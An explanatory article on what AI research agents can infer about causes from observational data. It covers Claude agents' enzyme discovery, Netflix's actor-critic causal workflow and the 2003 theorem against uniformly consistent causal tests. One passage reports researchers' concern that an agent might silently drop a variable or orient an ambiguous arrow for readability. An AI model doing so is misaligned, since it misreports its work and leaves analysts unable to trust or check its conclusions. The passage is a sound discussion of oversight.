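# What AI research agents can and cannot conclude about causes from passive data

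## Passive data, causal questions and the agents that now ask them

Causal inference is the part of statistics that deals with what would happen if somebody changed something, rather than what tends to occur together. The safest way to find out is to make the change and observe the result, as in a randomised experiment. Where that is too slow, too expensive or unethical, researchers fall back on passive data (also called observational data), which are records of a system that nobody manipulated for the study, such as hospital files or a company's logs. Research agents now do much of the work of analysing these records. They are language-model systems that choose analyses, run code and report conclusions over many steps. They can get through far more data than a human team can, but whether their reports can establish what causes what depends on a problem much older than the agents.

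A case from 2026 illustrates the difficulty. On 23 September the AI company Anthropic announced that about 950 copies of its model Claude, working as agents for 21 hours, had searched DNA databases and found an enzyme system resembling CRISPR, the bacterial machinery behind modern gene editing. The agents were looking for unusual reverse transcriptases, enzymes that copy RNA into DNA. According to Recul's *Claude found a viral DNA pattern; who found it first?* (2026), they collected more than 200,000 of these enzymes, picked out 3,500 candidate systems and wrote reports on 20. One of those 20 was the system Anthropic announced, which it called ART. It comes from viruses that infect bacteria and consists of a reverse transcriptase, a partner gene beside it, and a long row of evenly spaced repeats, each about 200 DNA letters long. *Autonomous AI agents discover reverse transcriptases with tandem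 repeat arrays*, by Yoon, Athukoralage and colleagues, reports that Claude spotted the repeats by examining the sequence directly. A conventional search pipeline sorts its hits by features chosen in advance, so it can easily miss an unexpected pattern like this.

All of this concerns a pattern that anyone with the sequences can check, but it doesn't establish what the system does. Anthropic's *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (2026) described the function as still unknown, and by Recul's account nobody had worked it out by mid-October. By then, human scientists had studied ART in the laboratory and found that the row of repeats produces a set of distinct short RNA molecules when the virus infects *Staphylococcus* bacteria. Recul takes this to show that the repeats are used for something, which seems slightly too strong, since organisms also copy DNA into RNA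 for no known purpose. A more telling experiment would delete the repeats, or the partner gene, and see what the virus can no longer do, and another 21 hours of searching the database would not replace that experiment.

(There is also a quarrel over credit. Mario Rodríguez Mestre, who did his doctorate at the University of Copenhagen, told CNN that his own unpublished work describes the same finding. He does not allege that Anthropic took it, but he suspects that people steered the search more than the company implied. Whoever is right, the function of ART is no clearer.)

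The pattern is still useful because it helps biologists decide where to experiment. CRISPR itself, as Anthropic points out, was first noticed as an odd repeat in bacterial DNA. But a claim about function is a claim about what an experiment would show.

### Seeing and doing

Suppose someone with a gas boiler and a car parked outside keeps a log over several winters and notices that the windscreen is usually frosted after nights of heavy gas use. Suppose also that 30% of nights are cold. On cold nights, the boiler runs hard 90% of the time and frost forms 80% of the time. On mild nights, those figures are 10% and 5%. Among cold nights, and among mild nights, heavy boiler use and frost are independent.

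By these figures, frost follows 64.6% of the heavy-gas nights and only 8.4% of the others, so heavy gas use is an excellent predictor of frost. If the owner instead tosses a coin each evening to decide whether to turn the boiler up or down, frost will follow 27.5% of the nights at either setting, because the weather no longer affects the boiler setting.

Setting a variable to a chosen value from outside, as the coin-tossing owner does, is an intervention. The usual notation for it is do(X = x), which keeps two easily confused quantities apart:

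- P(frost | gas = high) = 64.6%, the share of frosty mornings among nights when gas use *happened* to be high;
- P(frost | do(gas = high)) = 27.5%, the share there would be if somebody *made* it high.

The causal effect of one variable on another is the change in the average outcome when someone sets the first variable to one value instead of another. Here it is 27.5 minus 27.5, or zero, while the difference in the log is about 56 percentage points. Even a hundred winters of records would only make the 56 more precise, without closing that gap.

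### Graphs, and the assumptions that tie them to data

Researchers draw such situations as a causal graph, a diagram without cycles in which an arrow from X to Y means that X directly affects Y. The graph for the house is gas ← cold → frost. If the log has no column for outdoor temperature, cold is a hidden confounder, an unmeasured common cause of the supposed cause and the outcome.

A graph is useful only if it has consequences for data. These come from the Markov condition, the assumption that each variable is independent of its non-effects given its direct causes. In the house, gas use and frost are unrelated among nights of the same temperature. In the chain cold → gas → bill, knowing how cold it was doesn't help predict the bill once we know how much gas the boiler burned. The condition can fail if the graph leaves out a common cause. For example, if a graph contains only gas and frost,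 with no arrow between them, the condition implies that the two are independent, but the log shows they are not.

The Markov condition leads from the graph to independences in the data. Working backwards, from independences to the graph, takes a further assumption called faithfulness: variables are independent only because of the shape of the graph, never because effects happen to cancel. A thermostat is a device for breaking it. Let C be the cold outside in degrees, G the gas burned and T the indoor temperature, and suppose that, apart from unrelated disturbances,

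G = cC and T = bG − aC.

Each degree drop in outdoor temperature lowers the indoor temperature by *a* directly and raises it by *bc* through the boiler, so the total effect is *bc* − *a*. A perfectly tuned thermostat makes *bc* equal to *a*, and the log then shows no correlation between outdoor and indoor temperature. An analyst who relies on faithfulness will miss both causal paths and conclude that there are none.

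Exact cancellation is perhaps rare outside control systems, but near-cancellation is harder to dismiss. If the thermostat is slightly slow to respond, bc − a is small but not zero, and faithfulness holds. However, if the remaining correlation is 0.01, telling it apart from zero takes tens of thousands of nights of data. A log of one thousand nights looks just as it would if the effects cancelled exactly.

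The remaining term is identification. Passive data identify an effect when an unlimited supply of them, plus the stated assumptions, would fix its value. With the temperature in the log and the graph above taken as true, the effect of gas on frost follows from a formula:

P(frost | do(gas = g)) = Σ P(frost | gas = g, cold = c) × P(cold = c),

where the sum runs over the two kinds of night. Everything on the right is a frequency that anyone can count in the log, and it comes to 0.8 × 0.3 + 0.05 × 0.7 = 0.275 for either setting of the boiler. Take the temperature column away and the calculation is no longer possible. The same joint record of gas and frost could come from a world in which boilers somehow cause frost and the weather plays no part. The effect would then be 56 points rather than zero, and no number of nights could decide between the two. What rules out the frost-making boiler is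 background knowledge of boilers. Bareinboim, Zhang and Lee, in *An Introduction to Causal Reinforcement Learning*, accordingly describe causal inference as a way of combining data with knowledge about an environment.

Sometimes the researcher wants to learn the graph itself, a task called causal discovery. Its output is often less definite than it looks. The graphs X → Y → Z, X ← Y ← Z and X ← Y → Z all imply the same independence (X and Z are unrelated once Y is given), so a method that uses only independences cannot choose among them and returns all three. Zheng, Verma and colleagues (2026) warn in *Causal Discovery in the Era of Agents* that it is easy to read too much into such outputs, and that an agent's fluent explanation can make them sound more definite than the method warrants.

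### From a dataset to a causal claim

An agent makes a series of choices in going from a dataset to a causal claim, and a reader of the claim may see only the last one. The agent chooses a question and decides which columns will represent the cause and the outcome. It picks an adjustment set, meaning the variables that the comparison will hold fixed, as the formula above does with temperature. It picks an estimator, the statistical procedure (commonly regression) that turns the comparison into a number. Then it writes and runs the code and states the result in a sentence.

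The software gives no warning when one of these choices is bad. The riskiest choice is probably the adjustment set. If it omits a common cause, the estimate includes that cause's influence, as with the frost. Adjusting for something that the supposed cause brings about removes part of the real effect from the estimate.

Netflix has published a workflow that makes these steps unusually easy to see. It tests nearly all proposed product changes with A/B tests, which randomly assign users to one version or another, but it acknowledges that fully randomised tests cannot answer all its questions. For example, it cannot randomly assign members to enjoy video games. For such cases it released *oci-agent* (short for observational causal inference), which news sites covered in August 2026.

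InfoQ's *Netflix Open-Sources Agentic Workflow for Causal Inference* describes a workflow that starts with a human analyst, who prepares a template notebook (a document that holds code and its results together) and writes an analysis plan. The plan uses target trial emulation, in which the analyst describes the A/B test that would ideally have answered the question and the analysis tries to imitate that test with existing records. An agent called the actor turns the plan into a detailed specification, fills in the notebook and runs it. A second agent, the critic, rates the output as unsatisfactory, satisfactory with caveats or fully satisfactory, and recommends changes to the specification.

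Much depends on the checks that the critic has to go on. thenote.app's *A Human-Augmenting Agentic Workflow for Causal Inference*, a summary of Netflix's own account, lists four:

- Covariate balance: after adjustment, do the groups resemble each other in their recorded traits?
- Overlap: does each kind of member occur in every group, so that there is somebody to compare?
- Placebo outcomes: does the method also find an "effect" on something the supposed cause could not have influenced, such as behaviour from before it began?
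- Sensitivity analysis: how far does the answer move when the assumptions do?

Netflix's published example concerns whether new kinds of entertainment, such as games, keep people subscribed. In the plan, the cause was the number of days on which a member used the new offering, and the outcome was retention over two months. For comparison, the team also gave the plan to a Claude model without the rest of the workflow, and it produced an estimate using a simple linear regression. The full workflow's estimate was "just 25% of the baseline", as quoted by InfoQ. The critic had flagged a failed placebo test and a possible early-adopter bias, since the first people to try something new may be keen members who would have stayed anyway. Keenness would then affect both use and retention, making it a confounder like the cold night. According to thenote.app, the checks also found poor overlap, so the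 agent trimmed the sample to members who had a counterpart to compare with.

So the change in analysis removed three quarters of the estimated effect. That is a good reason to distrust a causal estimate that an agent produces in one pass, but it is weaker evidence that the smaller estimate is right. After trimming, the estimate applies only to the members who remain, and the true effect for them may differ from the effect for everyone else. If keenness leaves no trace in the logs, adjusting for recorded traits may not remove its influence. A placebo test can expose a hidden confounder, but passing it does not prove that there is none.

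Netflix asks how anyone can evaluate agents "on tasks without ground truth", and responds by publishing every intermediate step for people to inspect. The team also tried the workflow on data from a causal inference competition and found it "competitive" with benchmark systems. Such competitions usually simulate their outcomes so that the organisers know the true effect. A good score there suggests that the procedure works when its assumptions hold, but nobody can look up whether they hold for the games.

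In this workflow, the analyst still frames the question, supplies the context, weighs the assumptions and decides whether to believe the result. The agents do the repetitive work of running the notebook, repeating the analysis with different settings, tracking versions and drafting the report. In the DNA search, by contrast, Anthropic says that its scientists gave only high-level direction and that the agents judged which candidates looked interesting.

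Zheng and colleagues would draw the line more strictly still, at least for causal discovery. They think an agent may inspect data, explain methods and run a chosen algorithm, but should not supply arrows, directions or constraints for the graph unless a person explicitly adopts them as assumptions. They worry that an agent might drop a variable without saying so, or orient an ambiguous arrow to make the graph easier to read, and that nobody could later tell whether the arrow came from the data, the assumptions or the model's training. Their rule would make it clear where each arrow came from, but the assumptions a person adopts could still be false.

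### What could stand behind the claim

By contrast, someone who can run the experiment can randomly assign 5,000 people to each of two groups and count how many in each still subscribe after two months. The standard error of the difference is at most √(0.25/5,000 + 0.25/5,000), or one percentage point. In about 19 such experiments out of 20, the estimate will fall within two points of the true difference. The experimenter can say this before collecting any data and without knowing anything about what keeps people subscribed. Experiments are not always possible, however. *Closing the Loop in AI-Driven Biomedical Discovery* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2026) observes that each test in biomedicine is slow, costly and only partly informative, which makes it tempting to rely on analysis of existing records instead.

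Under the standard assumptions, an agent that draws causal claims from passive data cannot offer an experimenter's guarantee against error if hidden common causes or an unknown time order are possible. A 2003 theorem shows that, in this setting, no method that ever gives a definite verdict has a sample size that limits its chance of being wrong. Researchers have responded in four ways. Some recommend reporting only the range of effects that the data and the stated assumptions allow, even when that range includes zero. Others add stronger assumptions, in particular ones that rule out effects that nearly cancel each other, which restore the guarantee as long as they hold. A third group accepts methods that eventually reach the truth, though later data may reverse their conclusions along the way. A fourth looks outside the dataset to what people already know about the subject, which raises the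 question of whether an agent can be trusted to supply that knowledge itself.

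## The theorem: no sample size guarantees a correct verdict

Statisticians long assumed that passive data could not establish a causal effect unless the analyst had measured every common cause and knew which events came first. In the early 1990s Spirtes, Glymour and Scheines, and separately Pearl and Verma, published procedures that seemed to need neither. Given the Markov condition and faithfulness, these procedures can sometimes determine from passive data whether an arrow is present, even when there may be hidden confounders and the time order is unknown. Their answers provably converge on the truth as data accumulate.

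Robins, Scheines and colleagues (2003), in *Uniform consistency in causal inference*, explained how both sides could be right. The procedures do converge, but no sample size is large enough to guarantee that they are anywhere near the truth yet. (Scheines and Spirtes, two of the four authors, had helped to invent the procedures, so this was hardly an attack from outside.)

### A large effect that leaves no correlation

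Their example is about smoking. X is the number of cigarettes someone smokes in a year, Y is a measure of disease later on, and Z stands for all the common causes of the two, which nobody has recorded. Each variable has an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and they obey

X = 0.9Z + noise and Y = 0.72X − 0.8Z + noise.

Raising smoking by one standard deviation therefore raises disease by 0.72 standard deviations, which is a large effect. The correlation between X and Y is the sum of this effect and the contribution of the path through Z, which is 0.72 + 0.9 × (−0.8) = 0. Records of smoking and disease alone would show no relationship, however many there were.

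Faithfulness rules this world out, because the zero comes from cancellation. An analyst who assumes faithfulness can reason that if X and Y are uncorrelated, X does not affect Y. If they are correlated, the cause might be smoking or Z, so the procedure returns "no conclusion". People usually defend the assumption by arguing that exact cancellation would be a remarkable coincidence. The triples of coefficients that cancel form a surface with no volume, so coefficients drawn at random from a smooth distribution would have zero probability of landing on it.

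But they could easily be close to it. If −0.8 is changed to −0.79, the correlation becomes 0.72 − 0.711 = 0.009. Faithfulness now holds, and the effect of smoking is still 0.72. A standard test at the 5% level needs about 7.85/*r*² records to have an 80% chance of detecting a small correlation *r*, or about 97,000 records here. At −0.799, the correlation is 0.0009 and the test needs about 9.7 million.

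Suppose the true effect is always 0.72, and the analyst reports "no effect" whenever this test fails to find a correlation. The table gives the chance of that mistake.

| Coefficient of Z on Y | Correlation of X and Y | 10,000 records | 1 million records | 100 million records |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.79 | 0.009 | 85% | almost 0 | almost 0 |
| −0.799 | 0.0009 | 95% | 85% | almost 0 |
| −0.7999 | 0.00009 | 95% | 95% | 85% |

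The chance of error falls toward zero along each row as the sample grows, but at any given sample size it rises to 95% down the column. Because the analyst doesn't know which row describes the real world, even a hundred million records can't guarantee a correct verdict.

### Two meanings of "reliable"

To state this as a theorem about every possible method, Robins and colleagues define a test as a rule φₙ that takes *n* records and returns 0 for "no effect", 1 for "effect" or 2 for "no decision". θ is the causal effect of X on Y. A *world* is a causal graph together with its probabilities, and the theorem covers only worlds that satisfy the Markov condition and faithfulness. P_w(φₙ = 1) is the chance that the test returns "effect" when *w* is the true world.

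A rule that always returned "no decision" would never be wrong, and nobody would have any use for it. The theorem therefore concerns nontrivial tests. A test is nontrivial if, for at least one world *w* and one of the definite verdicts *j* = 0 or 1,

lim P_w(φₙ = j) = 1 as n → ∞.

The test must eventually settle on an answer in at least one possible world. This is a very weak requirement, since the test may abstain in all the others.

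A test is pointwise consistent if

- for every world with θ = 0, lim P_w(φₙ = 1) = 0;
- for every world with θ ≠ 0, lim P_w(φₙ = 0) = 0.

Each row of the table shows this. In each world, the chance of a false verdict approaches zero as the sample grows, at a rate that depends on the world.

A test is uniformly consistent if the *worst* chance of error goes to zero. Writing sup for the worst case over a set of worlds, the conditions are

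- lim sup{P_w(φₙ = 1) : θ = 0} = 0;
- for every δ > 0, lim sup{P_w(φₙ = 0) : |θ| ≥ δ} = 0.

No test could distinguish an effect of zero from an effect of one billionth, so the definition counts a missed effect as an error only if it is at least as large as δ, which the analyst may set at any positive value. The test still fails in the smoking example, where the hidden effect is 0.72.

An analyst who wants at most a 5% chance of error can calculate a sufficient sample size before collecting data if the test is uniformly consistent. If the test is only pointwise consistent, the sufficient size depends on the true state of the world. Zhang and Spirtes (2003), in *Strong Faithfulness and Uniform Consistency in Causal Inference*, note that this is awkward because the error bounds depend on the very effect the analyst is trying to learn about.

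Pointwise consistency is also rather easy to obtain. For the simpler setting without hidden confounders, *Causal discovery needs explicit epistemic standards* (Kugler, Henckel and Weichwald, 2026) shows how to build a pointwise consistent procedure from any method of proposing causal graphs, however bad. The procedure runs that method alongside one already known to be pointwise consistent, scores both graphs for fit with a penalty for complexity, and keeps the one that scores better. Even an agent that guessed graphs at random could acquire the same guarantee this way.

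Estimates of associations meet the stricter standard. The two-point margin of error for the subscription experiment, with 5,000 people in each group, also applies to a comparison of disease rates in random samples of 5,000 smokers and 5,000 non-smokers. But the guarantee doesn't extend to inferring the effect from the association, because the association can be close to zero even when the effect is large.

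### Why no test escapes

The proof pairs worlds that produce almost the same data but have different causal effects. For example, consider a hospital with 1,000 patients. A quarter of them are severely ill and will not recover with or without the drug, and the doctors give it to most of this group.

| | Treated | of whom recover | Untreated | of whom recover |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Severely ill | 200 | 0 | 50 | 0 |
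| Mildly ill | 300 | 250 | 450 | 250 |
| All patients | 500 | 250 | 500 | 250 |

Among mildly ill patients, 83% recover with the drug and 56% without it. Averaged over all patients, the drug raises the recovery rate by about 21 percentage points. But if the file has no column for severity, it shows that half the treated patients and half the untreated patients recovered. A second hospital, where the drug has no effect and every patient has a 50% chance of recovering, would produce the same kind of file.

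The first hospital violates faithfulness, so the assumption excludes it. But if we raise the recovery rate of its treated, mildly ill patients very slightly, treatment and recovery are no longer independent. Faithfulness then holds, and the effect is still about 21 points.

It remains to say how minute the change should be. Measure the gap between two worlds by the largest difference in the probability that they give to any event in the data (the *total variation distance*). If the gap is η for a single record, it is at most *n*η for *n* independent records. For any sample size *n* and any small ε, we can therefore choose a change so slight that the gap for the whole file is below ε. "The test returns 'no effect'" is itself an event in the data, so

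P_working(φₙ = 0) ≥ P_useless(φₙ = 0) − ε.

If the test correctly returns "no effect" 99% of the time in the hospital with the useless drug, it wrongly returns "no effect" almost 99% of the time in the other hospital. Collecting more records would eventually distinguish these two hospitals, but another pair would be similar enough to cause the same problem at the larger sample size.

It is even easier to construct a case where a verdict of "effect" is false. Whatever association the file contains, a hidden cause with four values, one for each combination of treatment and recovery, could alone determine both. The drug would then do nothing, but the file would look the same. So with only two recorded variables and a possible hidden confounder, even a pointwise consistent test can return only "no effect" or "no decision".

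The argument applies however the test works, whether it is a regression, a Bayesian calculation or a neural network. The 2003 definition excludes tests that involve chance, but the inequality holds for them too, provided that their random choices carry no information about which world is real. This matters for language-model agents, which can give different answers when run twice on the same file.

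The theorem holds even when a test is allowed to abstain. Neither consistency condition counts "no decision" as an error, so a test can abstain any number of times without penalty. It fails because of the definite verdicts it occasionally gives, since a test that gives a verdict in one world will give it about as often in another world where it is false.

If an analyst requires the chance of a false verdict to stay below 5% in every world with a hidden confounder, then by the same inequality the test can return each definite verdict at most about 5% of the time, even in worlds where that verdict is true. A rule that ignored the data and returned the verdict at random 5% of the time would do as well.

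Two companion results show how the problem depends on what the analyst records and assumes. If the analyst records Z, and Z takes only a few values, uniformly consistent tests exist. If Z is hidden and the analyst also gives up faithfulness, even pointwise consistency is impossible, because any zero association could then come from a working drug whose effect is exactly cancelled by Z's influence.

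### Inferring that something is a cause

With a third variable, faithfulness can also support a positive verdict. In the example of the house in winter, the chain is cold → gas → bill, and the time order is known. Cold nights tend to have high bills, but among nights with equal gas use, temperature and bill are unrelated.

Suppose some unrecorded factor, such as guests in the house, separately raised both gas use and the bill. A mild night with heavy gas use would then probably be a night with guests, so temperature would still help predict the bill among nights with equal gas use. In the data, it doesn't. Under faithfulness, the analyst can conclude that no such factor exists and that gas use affects the bill.

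Robins and colleagues prove that this inference, too, is pointwise but not uniformly consistent. Suppose cold and gas have a correlation of 0.5, gas and bill 0.6, and cold and bill 0.3. Since 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3, the chain from cold to gas to bill fits perfectly. So does a second world, in which gas has no effect on the bill. There, a hidden cause contributes 0.45 to the correlation of gas and bill, and a separate link between cold and the bill, of strength 0.3, contributes the remaining 0.15. Among nights with equal gas use, the two links happen to cancel. A slight change to the numbers makes the second world faithful, and if the change is small enough, the two worlds are as hard to tell apart as we like. We can rule out the second world because we already know that gas use affects the bill, but we couldn't do so from the correlations alone.

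### Estimates and confidence intervals

Reporting a number instead of a verdict doesn't help. Robins and colleagues allow an estimator to return the whole range of possible values when it can't narrow them down, much as a test may return "no decision". With hidden confounders, some estimators still converge on the truth in each world, but none do so uniformly.

The problem is worse for confidence intervals, because their usual definition already includes a uniform guarantee. A 95% interval should contain the true effect in at least 95% of samples, whatever the truth is. The 2003 paper shows that no interval can meet this requirement and also converge on the true effect as data accumulate.

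In *How long must an honest confidence interval be after causal discovery?*, Zhao (2026) measures how much longer a confidence interval must be to remain valid when one arrow in the graph may be very weak. The baseline is the interval of an analyst who already knows the graph, and its length shrinks in proportion to 1/√*n*. The paper assumes an easier setting, with linear models, Normal noise, no hidden confounders and a somewhat strengthened form of faithfulness.

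The answer depends on which arrow is weak. Suppose the analyst doesn't know whether a third variable, Z, is a confounder or a step on the way from X to Y. If the arrow between X and Z is weak, the two candidate graphs imply nearly the same effect, and the honest interval is longer by a bounded factor. If instead the weak arrow runs into X from some other variable, W, the analyst loses the means of telling the two graphs apart. Without that arrow, the graphs fit equally well but imply effects that differ by a fixed amount. The honest interval must then be longer by a factor that grows like √*n*, which completely cancels the usual shrinkage as the sample grows.

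Zhao also points out that the analyst can partly get around this by reporting a short interval for each candidate graph instead of one interval overall, for example "either about 0 or about 0.6". This set is honest, and its total length does shrink. A single interval that covers both values must also include everything between them, including effects that no candidate graph implies.

### Unknown time order, with nothing hidden

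The guarantee can fail without any hidden confounder if the analyst doesn't know which variables come first. Zhang and Spirtes analyse a case with four variables, and it is easy to put numbers on it. Let W₁ and W₂ be independent, let every variable have a standard deviation of 1, and compare two worlds:

- X = 0.3W₁ + 0.3W₂ + noise, and Y = 0.6X + noise;
- Y = 0.18W₁ + 0.18W₂ + noise, and X = 0.205W₁ + 0.205W₂ + 0.526Y + noise.

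Setting X one unit higher raises Y by 0.6 in the first world but has no effect on Y in the second, where the arrow runs from Y to X. Apart from rounding, all the correlations are the same in both worlds: 0.3 between each W and X, 0.18 between each W and Y, and 0.6 between X and Y.

Faithfulness excludes the second world because W₁ and W₂ are each unrelated to Y given X only by a coincidence of the coefficients. Shifting the correlations of W₁ and W₂ with Y by 0.001 each would make the second world faithful. A standard test would then need about 4.6 million records to detect either of the two relationships that reappear, and a smaller shift would require more.

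When the order of the variables is unknown and there are no hidden confounders, no test can safely conclude that X affects Y, because the arrow could always run the other way. A test can sometimes safely conclude that there is no effect, however. Robins and colleagues note that with only two variables and no confounder, only the absence of an effect can explain the absence of an association, whichever variable comes first.

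### More columns in the table

Recording more about each case may not solve the problem of hidden confounders. Robins and colleagues prove for linear models with Normal noise that no set of extra variables restores the guarantee, if any causal graph over them is possible. This holds even if an agent can go through all of the thousands of columns that health systems and companies often hold.

A set of equations, one for each recorded variable, can reproduce any Normal distribution of those variables. X comes first, Y second and the rest afterwards, and each variable depends on all those before it. If X and Y also have a hidden common cause, their correlation is the sum of the effect of X on Y and the path through the hidden cause, and nothing in the data determines the split. A correlation of 0.2 could be an effect of 0.2 with no confounding, or an effect of 0.9 with a hidden path worth −0.7.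 Changing the split leaves the equations for the remaining variables the same, so all their correlations stay the same too. If the resulting model violates faithfulness, a slight adjustment fixes it.

The guarantee can fail even when an analyst knows that some of the recorded variables come before X. That knowledge would rule out this construction, but it doesn't rule out the gas bill example, which has a known time order and an earlier variable.

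### What a test can still rule out

One remark in the 2003 paper is too strong. After the theorem on hidden confounders, Robins and colleagues add that for any specific *nonzero* effect there isn't even a nontrivial pointwise consistent test, but the hospital is a counterexample.

Of the 500 treated patients, 250 recovered. If all 1,000 patients had taken the drug, those 250 would still have recovered and the other 250 treated patients still would not have. We don't know how many of the 500 untreated patients would have recovered with the drug, so the recovery rate if everyone took it is somewhere between 25% and 75%. By the same reasoning, the recovery rate if nobody took it is also between 25% and 75%, so the effect must lie between −50 and +50 percentage points. With a large enough sample, a test can therefore safely reject the claim that the drug raises recovery by 60 points, without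 any assumption about confounders.

For an outcome between 0 and 1, such bounds are always exactly one unit wide and include zero, as Richardson, Hudgens and colleagues (2014) explain in *Nonparametric Bounds and Sensitivity Analysis of Treatment Effects*. They can exclude some large effects but can never show that there is an effect. For yes-or-no variables with a hidden confounder, the firm result therefore concerns verdicts on whether the effect is zero. A similar correction applies to the theorems on three variables and on unknown time order, which the paper also states for specific nonzero effects. The linear Normal theorem needs no correction, because effects in those models have no upper limit and the data exclude none of them.

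### When every confounder is in the file

Suppose now that the time order is known and the file contains every confounder. If the confounder takes only a few values, such as cold and mild in the previous section's frost example, the analyst can solve the problem by comparing cases with the same value and averaging the results. But Robins and colleagues warn that uniformity fails again when a confounder is continuous or takes a great many values, unless the analyst adds assumptions.

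*Nonparametric identification is not enough, but randomized controlled trials are* (Aronow, Robins and colleagues, 2021) illustrates the reason with a simulation in which the treatment has no effect. Each person has a score W between 0 and 1, recorded exactly. The simulation divides this range into narrow strips, 100 for each person in the sample. In every other strip, people have a 90% chance of treatment and, separately, a 90% chance of the outcome. In the strips between, both chances are 10%.

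In this population, 82% of the treated have the outcome, compared with 18% of the untreated, and the 64-point difference is entirely due to W. With a sample of 1,000 people, comparing treated and untreated people with similar scores leaves this difference almost unchanged. There are 100,000 strips, so a person's nearest neighbour is typically dozens of strips away and is about as likely to be in the other kind of strip as in the same kind. Doubling the sample would bring neighbours closer, but for every sample size there is a world with strips so narrow that the comparison still fails.

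Alternating strips are probably rare in nature, but software might produce something closer to them. Aronow and colleagues mention recommendation systems, which have many inputs and can change their decisions sharply when an input changes a little. Companies usually record the inputs but not the probability with which the system chose each option. Adjusting for the inputs can then perform badly, even though none of them are hidden. Where the probabilities are known, as in a randomised experiment, the problem goes away.

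Otherwise the analyst has to assume that people with similar scores really are similar. *Minimax Optimal Conditional Independence Testing* (Neykov, Balakrishnan and Wasserman, 2020) studies how such an assumption helps in testing whether X and Y are independent given a continuous Z. The assumption limits how fast the distribution of X and Y may change as Z changes. Sorting the records into bins of similar Z then makes uniform error control possible. If X and Y take a fixed number of values, the weakest dependence that a test can reliably detect shrinks like *n*^(−2/5), compared with *n*^(−1/2) for an ordinary correlation. Detecting a dependence ten times weaker therefore takes about 316 times as many records, instead of 100 times.

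Without any such limit, no test can be both safe from false alarms and useful. Shah and Peters proved in *The Hardness of Conditional Independence Testing and the Generalised Covariance Measure* (2018) that, for continuous variables, a conditional independence test that controls false alarms uniformly has no power to detect any dependence. The difference between dependence and independence can always lie in digits that nobody looks at. Suppose X and Y are related among people with similar Z, and we then write each person's X into the far decimal places of Z. Anyone who knew Z exactly would now know X, which makes X and Y independent given Z, but a measurement to ten decimal places would look the same as before.

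That result left open whether a test could be pointwise reliable. Published proofs that such tests exist turned out to contain errors. Sutherland (2026), in *Conditional Independence Is Not (Quite) Pointwise Testable*, showed that for continuous variables with no smoothness assumption, no test, even a randomized one, can both control false alarms pointwise in every independent world and eventually detect dependence in every dependent one. The result does not apply to discrete Z, and even in the continuous case a test can be consistent against all dependences above a chosen strength.

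This matters for the causal procedures because they consist largely of such tests. Spirtes and Zhang say in *A Uniformly Consistent Estimator of Causal Effects under the k-Triangle-Faithfulness Assumption* (2015) that the proofs of pointwise consistency rely on good independence tests within certain families of distributions. An agent that runs one of these procedures on continuous columns therefore assumes that the data come from such a family, in addition to assuming faithfulness, whether or not it reports this.

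### Why a better agent does not help

Without outside knowledge, a research agent can only turn the records into a report, and the theorem covers every way of doing that. If 950 copies of an agent analyse the hospital's file separately and take a majority vote, the result still depends only on that file, so the vote is "no effect" about as often when the drug works as when it's useless. Adding a critic, as Netflix does, can catch a coding error or a poor choice of adjustment set, but it can't distinguish a hospital where the drug works from one where it doesn't if their files look alike.

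More computing power doesn't help either. *Statistics in the Age of AI* (2026) contains a short proof for the case where two states of the world produce the same distribution of data but differ in the quantity of interest. An estimate that was reliable in both states would have to be close to two different numbers at once, so neither more data of the same kind nor a more capable AI system can help. The 2003 theorem extends this to states whose data distributions are not exactly the same, which unlimited data would distinguish but a given sample may not.

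*Why LLMs Fail at Causal Discovery and How Interventional Agents Escape* (2026) proves a similar-sounding result about language models. It considers "near-miss" graphs, which differ in their causal content but produce almost identical statistics. The paper shows that fine-tuning, preference training and examples in the prompt give a model only a limited ability to tell such graphs apart, at least in the lazy regime, where training barely changes the model's internal representations. A system built or trained differently might avoid this limit, whereas the theorem applies however the system is built.

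Switching to a method that doesn't use faithfulness isn't enough on its own either. Some methods infer the direction of an arrow from noise that isn't Normal, and others from nonlinear relationships. But noise can be almost Normal, and a relationship can be almost linear. *Causal Discovery beyond Conditional Independence* (2026) describes the same result in these cases, where the graph is always identifiable but the evidence can be too weak to use at the available sample size.

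More data of the same kind still help. With a hundred times as many records, a test can detect correlations a tenth as large, so fewer possible worlds can lead to a wrong verdict. An analyst who starts with a fixed, smooth probability distribution over the possible worlds will give the remaining misleading ones less and less weight as the data grow, and one of the four responses starts from this fact. Adding a column for severity would help the hospital more, because it would expose the cancellation at once, although another unrecorded difference between the patients could produce a new one.

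## First view: report only what the data bound

Many epidemiologists never expected passive data alone to settle a causal question, so the 2003 theorem gave them little reason to change how they work. They presume that a hidden confounder exists unless they have a specific reason to think otherwise, and they prefer reporting a range of possible effects to drawing a definite conclusion. Larry Wasserman, who proved the theorem with three others, defends this presumption in his lecture notes *Causal Inference*, in which one section is titled "Causal Discovery Is Impossible". He argues that an analyst who accepts the kind of inference in the gas bill example, where the correlations fit a chain of causes, must also accept that there are no confounders anywhere in the universe. He takes this as a hint that the reasoning has gone wrong.

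### How likely is it that nothing is hidden?

Robins and Wasserman had already made a fuller case in 1999, in *The Impossibility of Inferring Causation from Association Without Background Knowledge*. They argue that the world contains so many possible common causes of any X and Y that it would be surprising if none of them affected both. If there are 50 candidates, and each independently has a 20% chance of being a confounder, the chance that there is no confounder among them is 0.8⁵⁰, or about 1 in 70,000.

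Suppose the records show no correlation between X and Y. There may be no connection between them, or X may affect Y while a confounder almost exactly hides the effect. The second explanation requires a coincidence, which is less likely the closer the correlation is to zero. Since *n* records measure a correlation to within about 1/√*n*, the evidence against such a coincidence grows in proportion to √*n*. If the prior probability of "no confounder" is much smaller than 1/√*n*, that evidence is too weak to rule out the coincidence.

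Robins and Wasserman state this in terms of the posterior odds,

Bₙ = P(X affects Y | data) / P(X does not affect Y | data).

They prove that, under weak conditions, Bₙ stays bounded away from zero and infinity if the prior probability of no confounding shrinks faster than 1/√*n*. The odds therefore never become decisive, even if the analyst assumes faithfulness.

In a simple version, suppose X has a 50% chance of affecting Y, whether or not there is a confounder. If there is neither an effect nor a confounder, the true correlation is zero. Otherwise, any value between −1 and 1 is equally likely. The analyst then observes a correlation of exactly zero. The table gives the probability that X affects Y despite this result.

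| Prior chance of no confounder | 10,000 records | 1 million records | 100 million records |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 2.4% | 0.25% | 0.025% |
| 1 in 100 | 36% | 10% | 1.2% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 50% | 50% | 48% |

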